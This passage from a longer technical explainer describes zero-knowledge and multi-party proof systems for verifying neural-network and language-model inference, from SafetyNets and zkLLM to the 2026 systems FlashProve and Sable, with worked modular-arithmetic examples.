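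For matrix products, SafetyNets uses the sum-check that Thaler designed in 2013. Take a neuron with inputs 7 and 5 and weights 3 and 2, whose sum is 31. At x = 0 and x = 1, the line 3 − x gives the weights and the line 7 − 2x gives the inputs, so the server has to prove that (3 − x)(7 − 2x) adds up to 31 over those two points. It sends the polynomial 2x² − 13x + 21, and the client confirms that its values there, 21 and 10, add up to 31. The client then sends the challenge x = 10, where the polynomial equals 91. The client knows the weights, so it computes 3 − 10 = −7. The server claims that the inputs' line equals −13 at the same point, and the client confirms that (−7) × (−13) = 91. The claim about the inputs still has to be checked. In a deeper network, a second kind of sum-check, for the squaring step, turns it into a claim about the sums in the previous layer.

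Ghodsi and colleagues converted their networks to integers and measured error rates of 0.63% on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), 4.67% on a harder version with random backgrounds, and 25.7% on TIMIT (a speech-recognition set). Networks with squared activations were about as accurate as the same networks with ReLU.

They measured running times on the speech network, which has three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. Making the proof added 5% to the server's time, and the proof messages totaled less than 8 kilobytes for a batch of 2,048 inputs. Checking the proof was 8 to 82 times faster for the client than running the network. The speedup grew with the batch size because the client must read every weight to compute values like the −7 above, but only once per batch. Reading every weight takes about as long as running the network on one input, so a client with only one input would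 save no time.

The soundness error is at most three times the batch size times the total number of neurons, divided by the size of the field. The speech network has 1,845 inputs, 6,000 hidden neurons and 183 outputs, so with a batch of 2,048 the numerator is about 49 million. In a field of 2^61 − 1 elements, the bound is about 2^−35. This is easily small enough when a live client sends the challenges, but too large for a Fiat–Shamir proof.

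SafetyNets does not round between layers, so its numbers grow with every layer. On the digits with random backgrounds, multiplying inputs and weights by 4 before rounding them to integers gave a validation error of 18.8%, and multiplying by 16 gave 3.6%. The larger factor also raised the largest number in the network from 4 × 10^8 to 1.3 × 10^15. A factor of 64 would have raised it to 5.6 × 10^21, but a field of 2^61 − 1 elements can represent only positive and negative integers up to about 1.15 × 10^18 in magnitude. The speech network needed the larger prime 2^127 − 1 even though it had only three hidden layers.

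### Cheap products and expensive activations

Matrix products are relatively easy to prove at any scale. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a 32-token input, one of its steps multiplies a 32 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 3,072 matrix of weights, which takes about 75 million multiplications. The server's work in Thaler's sum-check grows with the number of matrix entries, and these two matrices together have only 2.4 million. Proving the product therefore takes far fewer operations than computing it, although each operation is slower because field elements are large.

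*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time for this proof from 0.25 to 0.037 seconds on a single thread. Because the weights are 16-bit integers, the server can list the small multiples of each field element it needs using only additions, then look up products instead of multiplying.

Activation functions are the hard part because sum-check needs polynomials of low degree, and ReLU is not one. Modulo 101, a polynomial that matched ReLU everywhere would be zero at the 51 points from −50 to 0 but not everywhere, so its degree would be at least 51. In a field of 2^61 elements, the degree would be over 10^18. Rounding, which deep networks need, is not a low-degree polynomial either. In each block of GPT-2, the activation function alone needs 196,608 roundings for a 32-token input if the server computes it in the obvious way.

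### One ReLU by bits and by table

Suppose the sums in a toy network all lie between −4 and 3, and one neuron's sum is −3. The correct ReLU output is 0, and there are two common ways to prove it.

In the first, the server adds 4 to −3, which gives 1, and supplies the three binary digits 0, 0 and 1. The circuit checks that each digit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, that 4 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 1 equals −3 + 4, and that the output equals the leading digit times −3. The leading digit is 1 exactly when the original number is zero or more, so the output is the number itself in that case and 0 otherwise. An operator who wants the output to be −3 must set the leading digit to 1. The other two digits would then have to contribute −3, which is 98 modulo 101, but they can contribute at most 3.

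In the second, both sides hold a table of every possible sum with its correct output, and the server proves that each of its pairs appears there. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, use a version that suits sum-check. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with sums −3, 2 and −3 and outputs 0, 2 and 0. The server commits to these numbers. The client picks a random number, say 10, and both sides merge each pair into the sum plus 10 times the output:

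| Sum | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Merged | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 33 |

The three neurons become −3, 22 and −3. The server commits to a count for each column, which is 2 for −3, 1 for 22 and 0 for the rest. The client then picks a second random number, say 13, and the server proves that

1/(13 − 3) + 1/(13 + 22) + 1/(13 − 3) = 2/(13 − 3) + 1/(13 + 22).

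The left side has one term per neuron and the right side has one term per column of the table, so a sum-check can handle both. Modulo 101, each side is 91 + 26 + 91 = 208, which reduces to 6.

If the operator had claimed −3 as the first neuron's output, its merged value would have been −33. The left side would then have been 5 + 26 + 91 = 122, which is 21 modulo 101. No column holds −33, so no set of counts makes the two sides equal as formulas. Any set the operator commits to in advance can make them match for at most ten of the 101 possible challenges. In a field of realistic size, the chance of a match is negligible.

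*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods, splitting a number into bits and looking it up in a table. Its compiler lays a computation out as a grid of numbers, and proving time grows with the size of the grid. Splitting a b-bit number takes b + 2 cells. A lookup takes two cells, but the table needs at least 2^b rows. For a single 16-bit ReLU in a grid of about a million rows, splitting the number with checks already in the grid is the better choice, because it adds 32 rows while a lookup adds three whole columns. For 262,144 ReLUs, splitting the numbers this way would take about eight million rows, and the table is likely to be better. Networks have so many activations that recent systems mostly use lookups.

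Tables also have to stay small. Sun and colleagues use two, one for rounding and one for ReLU. Suppose the scale factor is 16 and a neuron's raw sum is 75, representing about 4.7. The server supplies the rounded value 5 and the remainder −5, and proves that 75 = 16 × 5 − 5. A lookup in the first table confirms that the remainder lies between −8 and 7, which rules out a rounded value of 4 with remainder 11. A lookup in the second confirms that ReLU of 5 is 5. With 16 bits each for the rounded value and the remainder, the two tables total 131,072 rows, while a single table for both steps would have over four billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes another system that cuts large inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits to keep its tables small.

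### Softmax and division

Language models use softmax in the attention step of every layer to determine how much the other tokens influence each token. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, so every output depends on all the scores. A lookup table for softmax over 32 scores of 16 bits each would need 2^512 rows.

Sun and colleagues remove the division from softmax. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the output unchanged, and for the right number the exponentials already add up to 1. The server finds this number, and the proof only has to show that the outputs add up to 1, within a small tolerance for rounding. The exponentials come from tables that each cover one part of the exponent. For example, e^−23 is e^−20 times e^−3, so a table for tens and another for units can replace one with a hundred entries. The tolerance gives an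 operator a little freedom in choosing the number to subtract. Sun and colleagues put the total error on the output at about 0.01, comparable to the rounding in ordinary half-precision arithmetic.

Qu and colleagues keep the division, but the server does it outside the circuit, and the circuit checks the answer by multiplication. To show that 17/5 rounds to 3, the server proves that 2 × 17 = 34 is at least 5 × 5 = 25 and less than 5 × 7 = 35. An answer of 4 would fail because it would require 34 to be at least 35. The same approach works for square roots, which language models use to normalise the values in a layer.

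Each of these tests requires a lookup to show that a number lies in a permitted range, so Qu and colleagues also look for roundings to skip. If one step rounds its result and the next step rounds again, the server can often prove both with a single test. This halves the roundings in GPT-2's activation function, to 98,304 per block, without reducing accuracy, because rounding once is at least as exact as rounding twice.

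### Fixing one model for every client

SafetyNets requires the client to have the weights, but a company that sells access to a model usually wants to keep them secret. A proof that *some* weights turn the client's input into the answer isn't enough, because the company could choose weights that produce almost any answer. For example, the weighted sum of the inputs 7 and 5 is 31 with weights 3 and 2, but 34 with weights 2 and 4.

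The company therefore publishes a commitment to its weights before it answers any questions. In the Pedersen scheme from the auditable protocols, with g = 64, h = 122 and multiplication modulo 607, the weights 3 and 2 with random numbers 4 and 6 have the commitments 247 and 347. In the sum-check above, the client needed the value of 3 − x at 10, which is −9 times the first weight plus 10 times the second. From the commitments alone, the client computes 247^−9 × 347^10 = 515, which must be a commitment to that combination. The server then opens it by sending −7 and the matching random number, −9 × 4 + 10 × 6 = 24. Because −7 is 94 modulo 101, the client checks that 64^94 × 122^24 is 515. A server that used other weights could not open 515 to the value it needed. Real systems prove the opening without disclosing the −7, because a client who collected enough such values could solve for the weights.

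The server now proves that it knows weights that open the published commitment, and that the model with those weights produces this output from this prompt. The client can compute on the commitment directly, so the circuit does not have to recompute it, as it would with the hash that Garg and colleagues proposed.

Qu and colleagues have the company commit to its model once and reuse the commitment for every user. Clients who check their proofs against the same commitment know they are getting the same model. The architecture, meaning the number and type of layers, has to be public. The company must also put the commitment where every client can see it, or it could give one client a commitment to its best model and another a commitment to a cheaper one.

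Sun and colleagues needed up to 21 minutes to compute the commitment for models with 13 billion parameters. The commitment is much smaller than the model, at 10 to 11 megabytes, because each published group element covers a whole row of weights.

### From image classifiers to language models

The first large networks to get efficient proofs were convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images and slide small grids of weights across them. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *zkCNN*, devised a sum-check for convolutions that makes proving a large enough convolution less work than computing it. They proved a prediction by VGG16, a network with 15 million parameters, in 88.3 seconds. The proof was 341 kilobytes long and took 59.3 milliseconds to check. They estimated that an earlier system, vCNN, would need 31 hours for the same task. They also proposed proving a secret model's accuracy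 on a public data set, so that a company could back up an advertised score without releasing the weights.

A year later, *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) presented the first non-interactive proofs for networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, which are full-sized and much harder to classify than the tiny images used in earlier tests.

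These were special-purpose protocols, and a network with a new type of layer needed new cryptography. *ZKTorch* (2025) contrasts them with compilers, which translate any model into a general proof system. One such compiler, ZKML, takes a model written for TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, and chooses among many equivalent grid layouts by estimating the proving time of each. With only one way to implement each operation, proofs took up to 24 times longer. For matrix products, the server computes the product in the ordinary way and proves only the comparison from Freivalds' test, which is built into the circuit. Unlike Pinocchio, ZKML doesn't need new secret keys for each program. Its main version uses a single set of public values, generated jointly by more than 75 participants, that works for every model up to a certain size.

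Chen and colleagues used ZKML on image classifiers, an image generator, the model that ranked posts on Twitter, and a reduced version of GPT-2 with 81.3 million parameters. Proving took about six minutes for the Twitter model and about an hour for the reduced GPT-2. Converting three image classifiers to integers changed their accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

zkLLM and zkGPT went back to protocols built for one family of models:

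| | ZKML | zkLLM | zkGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reduced GPT-2, 81.3 million parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | GPT-2, about 120 million parameters |
| Hardware | 128 virtual CPUs, 1 TB of memory | One Nvidia A100 GPU | 16-core CPU, 200 GB of memory |
| Proving | 3,652 s | 803 s | 21.8 s |
| Proof size | 28 kB | 188 kB | 101 kB |
| Checking | 18.7 s | 3.95 s | 0.35 s |

Checking ZKML's proof for the reduced GPT-2 takes longer than running the model, which needs only about 190 million arithmetic operations, a fraction of a second's work for a laptop. Such a proof is therefore useful only to a client that wants assurance about a model whose weights it is not allowed to see.

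Sun and colleagues timed proofs of one pass over a 2,048-token text. Proving time grew much more slowly than model size. OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest OPT model, but its proof took 713 seconds, compared with 74. Converting Llama 2 to integers raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, only from 6.520 to 6.528. Thirteen billion parameters was a large step in 2024, but FlashProve and Sable handled much larger models in 2026.

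Qu and colleagues' 21.8 seconds is for a 32-token input, so it is not directly comparable with Sun and colleagues' 803 seconds. Qu and colleagues ran the other systems on GPT-2 themselves. ZKML took 4,026 seconds on a 32-thread machine, about 185 times as long as zkGPT. zkLLM took 15.8 seconds, but on a GPU with roughly 30 times the raw computing power of the CPU that ran zkGPT. Qu and colleagues conclude that zkGPT would probably be faster than zkLLM on the same hardware, which is plausible but untested, since they have no GPU version of zkGPT.

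Part of zkGPT's speed comes from rearranging the circuit. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the server works through the layers one at a time, and with a small model most of a processor's cores are barely used at each layer. Qu and colleagues have the server commit to the rounded results of every layer at the start. This makes the checks on different layers independent, so the server can place them side by side in a wide, shallow circuit. The proof takes 21.8 seconds, compared with 36.5 without this change. Lookups account for 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds, while the matrix products that make up most of ordinary inference take about 1.5 seconds on a single thread.

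In March 2025, Polyhedra released a compiler for PyTorch, the library researchers use to write most models. According to Polyhedra's *New Compiler, zkPyTorch, Accelerates Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Machine Learning*, a proof for VGG-16 takes about 2.2 seconds on a single CPU core, and a proof for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters takes about 150 seconds per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours if the server proved each token separately.

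One proof can cover many tokens, because a single pass over the prompt and the finished answer yields the model's prediction at every position. zkLLM's proof of a pass over 2,048 tokens averages about 0.4 seconds per token, though on a much more powerful chip. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes a later version of zkPyTorch that also proves several tokens together. The company applied it to Google's Gemma 3.

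## Proofs over private data, 2020 to 2026

The neural-network proofs from SafetyNets to zkPyTorch all come from a server that can read the client's input, so the two health centres could not use them. In 2015, Trinocchio split the work of one Pinocchio proof among three servers, which hid the input as long as no two of them pooled their shares. Later researchers extended this to other proofs and other numbers of servers, while others replaced the group with a single server that computes on encrypted data.

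### One proof from several provers

*Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Ozdemir and Boneh, 2022) gave a general method for running a zkSNARK's proving algorithm as a multi-party computation. As in Trinocchio, the servers compute the function on shares of the secret data. They then compute the proof on shares too and combine the results into one ordinary proof, which the client checks as if a single prover had made it.

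Making a proof typically takes thousands of times as long as the computation it covers, and multi-party computation can add another factor of thousands, so naively combining the two would be impractically slow. But most of a prover's work consists of steps that each server can carry out on its own shares without sending messages.

Division is one such step. In the Pinocchio example, the prover divided 16x² − 48x + 32 by (x − 1)(x − 2) and got 16. Suppose two servers hold shares of that polynomial modulo 101, and each divides its own share:

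| | Share of the polynomial | Quotient | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 20x² + 3x + 50 | 20 | 63x + 10 |
| Server 2 | 97x² + 50x + 83 | 97 | 38x + 91 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 16x² + 53x + 32 | 16 | 0 |

Neither share divides evenly, but the remainders cancel and the quotients add up to 16. Each server computes the curve point for its quotient, and the two points combine into the point for 16.

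The servers need to exchange messages only when they multiply one secret by another. Groth16, a more compact successor to Pinocchio, needs one multiplication triple per gate. Plonk, another popular zkSNARK, needs the running products of a long list of secrets. To avoid a round trip for each item, the servers replace each item x with r·x/r′, where r and r′ are random and r′ serves as the next item's r. They can then reveal all the masked items at once and multiply the revealed values. The inner masks cancel, so the servers only have to remove the two outer masks from each running product.

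Proofs that rely on hash functions fit this method badly. Hashing shared data takes hundreds of secret multiplications per hash, even with hash functions designed for the purpose. Each server could hash its own shares, but then proof size and checking time would grow with the number of servers. This is a drawback because hash-based proofs are the ones that need no trusted party to generate keys.

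The proof, like Trinocchio's, is sound even if every server is malicious. Privacy requires one honest server with the multi-party protocol SPDZ, and an honest majority with the faster protocol that Ozdemir and Boneh also tested. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024) applies the same theorem to zero-knowledge proofs of any length.

The proof shows only that the servers collectively know the data, and one of them may know none of it. Any participant can block the proof. A participant can also enter whatever data it likes and learn whether the combined data satisfies the statement, because an invalid input produces no valid proof. If the statement were that two centres' records start with the same bit, one centre could learn the other's first bit this way.

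### What sharing the prover costs

Ozdemir and Boneh measured proving times on single-core cloud machines with links of 3 gigabits per second. Three servers with an honest majority took about as long as one ordinary prover, while servers using SPDZ took about twice as long because each server repeats the work on its tags. For circuits of fewer than about a thousand gates, most of the time was network delay. On slow links, data transfer takes most of the time. Two servers making a Groth16 proof for a million gates exchange about 134 megabytes. At 2022 cloud prices, that proof cost about three cents, compared with half a cent for a single prover.

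They did not time the preparation of multiplication triples, but this hardly matters because a fast protocol prepares a million triples in about five seconds, while Groth16 needs more than three minutes to prove a million gates.

For neural networks, it matters much more that the servers must first compute every wire of the circuit on shares. If the circuit handles ReLU by splitting numbers into bits, the servers have to produce those bits without seeing the numbers, which is the slow step in private inference. The factor of one or two multiplies only the proving time, which is already long.

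Checking that the inputs match published commitments can also take up most of the circuit. In one of Ozdemir and Boneh's examples, several banks prove that a customer's net balance exceeds a threshold. Each transaction takes about 364 gates, about 300 of which check a hash in the bank's commitment. A million-gate proof therefore covers only about 2,900 transactions, and three banks would need about 165 seconds to produce it.

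Each server in this scheme does at least as much work as a single prover would. In *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues aimed to fully distribute the proving work among the servers while keeping security against malicious ones.

### Holding a model to its training data

A model owner may also have a motive to cheat. Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021), in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, changed one parameter in a model that passed a fairness test. The new model was more accurate but unfair, so an owner could profit by having the fair model certified and then using the unfair one.

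Their remedy works inside a two-party computation. The owner publishes several partial hashes of the model in advance, and the client picks one at random for the computation to check. This check runs 60 times faster than one using SHA-3, a standard hash function. A swapped model fails it almost half the time, and the client then has evidence of cheating that it can show to anyone. That risk may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but the check gives a far weaker guarantee than a proof.

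*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that extends such checks to the training data. One intended use is for banks that train a credit model together and must later explain its decisions. An auditor learns little if a bank can bring a cleaned-up data set to the audit instead of the one it trained on.

In Arc, each data owner commits to its data before training. The servers train the model on shares and commit to the result, and the servers and data owners sign all the commitments. At inference, the servers check the model against its commitment and commit to the client's input and prediction. The client keeps the commitments and signatures as a receipt, which is 720 bytes regardless of the model's size. If the client later questions the prediction, a group of servers takes the committed data, model and prediction as shared inputs and can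 compute, for example, which training examples or which features of the client's record influenced the prediction most.

The servers must check that the shares they receive match a commitment. In Arc, the owner commits to a polynomial whose coefficients are the data. For the values 7 and 5, the polynomial is 7x + 5x². The servers then draw a random point, say 10, where the polynomial equals 570, or 65 modulo 101. With the shares from the first example, server 1 computes 60 × 10 + 90 × 100, which is 5 modulo 101, and server 2 computes 48 × 10 + 16 × 100, which is 60. The sum is 65, and the owner proves that the committed polynomial has the same value at 10. If the owner had shared 8 instead of the committed 7, the sum would have been 75, which doesn't match. In the real protocol, a random mask hides the 65.

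Evaluating the polynomial takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers, so this check is much faster than recomputing a hash on shares. Pedersen commitments to each number separately are slower still, because the servers must create one for every parameter of the trained model. Lycklama and colleagues compared the three on a local network with passive security, extrapolating some of the longer runs:

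| Model | Private training | Added by Arc's check | Added by SHA-3 | Added by Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 parameters | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s | 570 s |
| Image classifier, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

The checks for a single prediction take between a few seconds and a few minutes, at least ten times as long as the inference itself.

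Arc does not guarantee correct results when all the servers collude. After computing on shares, the servers jointly sign the result, and colluding servers can sign any prediction. Arc requires a proof of training or inference only when a machine computes on unencrypted data, and that machine can read all of the data. Each phase therefore has either privacy or a proof. Replacing the signature with a collaborative proof would provide both, but the servers would then have to prove the whole network's computation.

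Any server can stop training or inference without being identified. Audits must identify whoever stops them, because otherwise a dishonest party could stop every audit without being caught. The servers first run a fast protocol, and if it aborts, they repeat the audit with a slower one that identifies the cheater. Repeating the audit is safe because the commitments force everyone to enter the same data again.

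*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses commitments and provides security with abort. It lets a buyer estimate how much a seller's data would improve a private transformer, the type of network behind language models. It takes about two hours for one batch of data on a large model, and relies on a dealer who follows the protocol.

### Naming cheats and finishing without them

Rivinius and colleagues combine public commitments, which let outsiders identify cheats, with Shamir's secret sharing. The servers can then finish the computation after somebody cheats, because they don't need everyone's share.

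Suppose nine servers run an election and any six shares reconstruct a secret. If up to three servers cheat or drop out, the other six still deliver the result. The votes stay private if at most five servers are corrupt. Seven malicious servers can read the votes and block the count, but they cannot get a false count accepted. Blocking the count takes at least four servers, and anyone can identify them.

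Excluding the cheats and starting again would be simpler, but voters would have to vote again, and a cheat in an auction could study the bids from the failed round before bidding again. Gai, Wang and colleagues also avoid restarts in *A Scheme of Robust Privacy-preserving Multi-Party Computation via Public Verification*. A program on a blockchain checks each server's encrypted share of the output and can reject a false share without access to the result, but the scheme assumes that clients follow the protocol.

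The 2025 protocol by Wang and colleagues needs fewer honest servers because the remaining servers can recover a cheating server's share. Each server holds encrypted copies of the others' shares, and a dependable third party can release the cheating server's key. The third party can release the keys of at most all but two servers. If it released one more, the last server would have every share and could read the data. The third party must not collude with any server, because that server could use the keys to read the data.

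| System | Honest parties needed for privacy | For correctness | For delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdemir and Boneh | One server, or a majority in the faster version | No server, but whoever generated the keys | Every server |
| Arc, computing on shares | One server in each phase, or a majority in the version tested | The same | Every server |
| Rivinius and colleagues, nine servers, six shares needed | Four servers | No server | Six servers |
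| Wang and colleagues | One server and the third party | The client and the third party, which prepare the commitments | Two servers, the client and the third party |

Wang and colleagues describe their protocol as slightly slower than SPDZ, but it took about 63 times as long in their own benchmark. On a small network with squared activations, SPDZ took 0.0036 seconds per input, the 2022 protocol by Rivinius and colleagues took 0.135 and theirs took 0.227. Replacing a cheating server's share and finishing with two servers took 0.211 seconds, slightly less than an honest run with three.

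They also tested inference with logistic regression, in which the servers compute one weighted sum and the client does the rest. Accuracy matched ordinary computation, at 88.33% on a breast-cancer data set and 100% on 40 iris flowers. But the cancer model needs only 30 multiplications per patient, so these tests are a poor guide to the resources larger networks would need.

### When the client's own device is corrupt

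All of these guarantees assume a working client device, and the auditable protocol of 2014 also assumes that nobody tampered with g and h. Baldimtsi, Kiayias and colleagues dropped both assumptions in *Crowd Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and End-to-end Verifiable Multiparty Computation* (2020). They consider an attacker who controls every server and every user's phone and has chosen any setup values.

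The attacker controls the phones, so the random challenges must come from the human users, who are bad at choosing random numbers and cannot do cryptography in their heads. Baldimtsi and colleagues have each user contribute a few bits, then combine everyone's bits into the challenges. Some users may work for the attacker and pick their bits after seeing everyone else's, so the combining function must limit a minority's influence on the result. The number of corrupt users the scheme tolerates grows more slowly than the crowd, so the tolerated fraction shrinks as the crowd grows.

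The servers post the opening messages of their proofs before the users submit their inputs, and they answer the challenges when they publish the result. Each user then passes some audit data to a verifier, which can be any device or organisation the user trusts to run the check. A public board must also show everyone the same record.

Perfect correctness is impossible in this setting because a single user cannot reliably catch their phone altering their input. If the function outputs whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd or even, changing one input reverses the answer, whereas a few altered votes change a vote count by only a few. The protocol therefore guarantees that the result is close to the true one, and how close depends on the function. Baldimtsi and colleagues list training a classifier on private data as an application, but the guarantee is useful there only if a few altered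 records cannot change the classifier much.

### One server that cannot read the data

Against servers that all collude, privacy requires something like fully homomorphic encryption, in which the server never has the key.

A toy version works modulo 100 with the key 7. To encrypt 3, the client picks a random number, 23, and a small error, 1, and computes 23 × 7 + 10 × 3 + 1 = 192, which is 92 modulo 100. The ciphertext is (23, 92). To decrypt it, the client computes 92 − 23 × 7 = −69, which is 31 modulo 100, rounds to 30, and divides by 10 to get 3. In the same way, (45, 37) encrypts 2 with an error of 2. The server can add the two ciphertexts to get (68, 29), from which the client computes 53, rounds to 50, and gets 5, the sum of 3 and 2. Real keys contain hundreds of numbers or more, and the errors stop an attacker from solving for them. But the errors grow with every operation and eventually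 make the answer wrong, so in a long computation the server must reduce them with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

Encryption alone does not guarantee a correct answer. The server can add 10 to the second number of any ciphertext, which raises the hidden value by 1, without the client noticing. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) points out that nearly all work on homomorphic encryption assumes the server follows the protocol, and that a malicious server can also break privacy.

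Suppose the client expects the answer 0 or 1 and sends its request again whenever it gets anything else. Instead of a real answer, the operator returns (1, 21), which decrypts to 21 − 7 = 14 and rounds to 1, so the client carries on. Next time he returns (1, 22), which decrypts to 15 and rounds up to 2, so the client repeats its request. From these two reactions, without seeing any decrypted value, the operator can work out that 22 minus the key is 15. The key is therefore 7, and he can read everything the client has encrypted with it. According to Viand and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated practical attacks of this kind on all the major schemes.

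The server should therefore prove that its ciphertext is the result of running the agreed computation on the client's ciphertexts. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) adds that the client must check the proof before decrypting, and must not decrypt a result that fails. If anyone can check the proof, the operator already knows whether the client will accept it, so he learns nothing new from the client's reaction. The health centres would then have privacy and correctness without an honest server, though the server could still refuse to answer. The centres would also have to split the decryption key, because a centre that held the whole key could read the other's records if it obtained the ciphertexts.

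Viand and colleagues also consider authentication tags, like those in SPDZ, that the server can compute on. Only the client can make tags for new data, so they do not work when the server supplies the model's weights. A proof can cover inputs from the server, including these weights.

The server can save work by making the proof under the encryption as well, but this can leak private data. The server proves only that the original network ran correctly, which is a much smaller computation than the encrypted version, and the client decrypts the proof along with the answer. A malicious server can add x − 7 to the encrypted proof, where x is the patient's questionnaire value. If x is 7, the proof is unchanged and the client accepts. Otherwise the client rejects, so its reaction reveals whether x is 7. In *Northstar*, Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues (2026) note that this approach leaks at least one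 bit of the data. Gennaro and colleagues' scheme had the same weakness.

### The cost of proving encrypted computation

Proving the encrypted computation itself avoids this leak but takes far more work. Efficient schemes store encrypted numbers as long polynomials. The server multiplies two polynomials quickly by converting them to their values at fixed points, but it needs the coefficients again to check that numbers are small, so it repeatedly converts between the two forms. Earlier researchers proved every step of each conversion inside the circuit. According to Yeoh and colleagues, proving a single bootstrapping operation this way took nearly half an hour.

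*Northstar* replaces those steps with a comparison at one random point. For example, the polynomial 3 + 2x modulo 101 has the values 23 and 84 at the fixed points 10 and 91. The server commits to both the coefficients and the two values, and the client then draws a random point, say 5. The coefficients give 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, and the line through the two values also gives 13, so they match. If the server had committed to a false value, the line would almost certainly have given a different result.

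Yeoh and colleagues report that their method is the first to prove that bootstrapping was done correctly with a short proving time, a short checking time and a small proof. The best earlier system was inefficient on at least one of the three, depending on its settings.

A neural network needs many bootstrapping operations. In this scheme, each one can also apply an activation function to an encrypted number. Proving one operation for each of the 40 neurons in the drug-use network would take about 20 hours with the older method. zkGPT needs 98,304 roundings for the activation function in each block of GPT-2. If each rounding needed one bootstrapping operation and each proof took one second, a server proving them one at a time would need about 27 hours per block.

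## Proofs for models of 30 to 400 billion parameters, 2026

Proving a neural network's work on encrypted data still takes far too long for a language model, but proving is easier when the server may read the prompt. In November 2026 two groups published systems that prove the output of large language models on a single GPU. Anthropic, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, released FlashProve and tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Tomer Solberg of the company MoonMath.ai released Sable and tested it on models with about 30 billion parameters.

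*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares FlashProve and its own system with zkLLM by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters that each token uses. zkLLM needed about 30 trillionths of a second in 2024. FlashProve needs 0.56, and Sable needs 0.48 to 0.75 on a conventional model. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's. Much of the rest probably comes from arithmetic on smaller numbers and from faster commitments.

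### Why the server has to run an integer model

A proof shows that an exact relation holds between numbers, so the model must have exactly one correct answer for each input. Ordinary language models don't meet this requirement because GPUs compute with floating-point numbers. These keep only a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions affects the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is therefore 0 if the GPU works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first.

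The order depends on the program that multiplies the matrices and on how many requests the GPU handles together. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues note that running the same inference twice often gives different results because of such numerical noise. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores, and every later token depends on that choice.

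Solberg therefore defines an integer version of the model in which a fixed rule or a published table determines every step. The numbers passed between layers are 24-bit integers, but the matrix products take 8-bit inputs. To convert each row, the server divides it by the smallest power of two that brings every entry within ±127, then rounds. For example, the row (300, −50, 7) is divided by 4 and becomes (75, −12, 2). The proof must also show that 4 is the smallest power of two that works. Otherwise an operator could divide by 128 and use (2, 0, 0), which loses nearly all the information.

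zkLLM also converted its models to integers, but its softmax test had a small tolerance that left the operator some freedom. Sable leaves none, so the server has to answer its clients with the integer model itself. If it answered with the original model and tried to prove the integer one, the two would soon disagree about a token. Commercial systems have similar restrictions. The start-up Attestable, which announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026, converts its matrix multiplications to integers too and for now accepts at most 16K tokens, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

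### When a sum wraps around

zkLLM and zkGPT do their arithmetic modulo primes of about 250 bits, where every number in a neural network fits easily. But a processor has to split such large numbers into several pieces to multiply them. Sable uses the prime 2,130,706,433, which is just under 2^31, so each number fits in a single machine word and the arithmetic is much faster. The drawback is that sums in a large model can reach the size of the prime.

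This can happen in the attention step. At each position, the model multiplies the value of each earlier token by a weight, adds up the products, and divides by the total weight. In Sable's formats a weight is at most 1,024 and a value at most 127. Suppose that a text has 16,384 tokens, the longest that Solberg tested, and that every token has the largest weight and the largest value. The sum is

16,384 × 1,024 × 127 = 2,130,706,432,

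and dividing by the total weight of 16,777,216 gives 127, as it should. But the sum is one less than the prime, so it is the same as −1 in this arithmetic. An operator could claim that the sum is −1, which makes the average round to 0, and a proof that tested the sum only modulo the prime would accept the claim.

Solberg avoids this by splitting the sum into blocks of 4,096 tokens. Each block's sum is at most 532,676,608, about a quarter of the prime, so it cannot wrap around. The server rounds the block sums before adding them together. *Sable* gives such a bound for every equation in the proof, so any equation that holds modulo the prime also holds for ordinary integers.

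Rounding needs bounds too. To prove modulo 101 that 35/16 rounds to 2, a server can supply the quotient 2 and the remainder 3, and a table lookup confirms that the remainder lies between −8 and 7. But 16 × 21 + 2 is 338, which is also 35 modulo 101, so a dishonest server could claim that 35/16 rounds to 21, with remainder 2. A second lookup that limits the quotient to between −3 and 3 rules this out. Before Solberg added one such bound to Sable, a randomised search found false values that the existing checks would have accepted.

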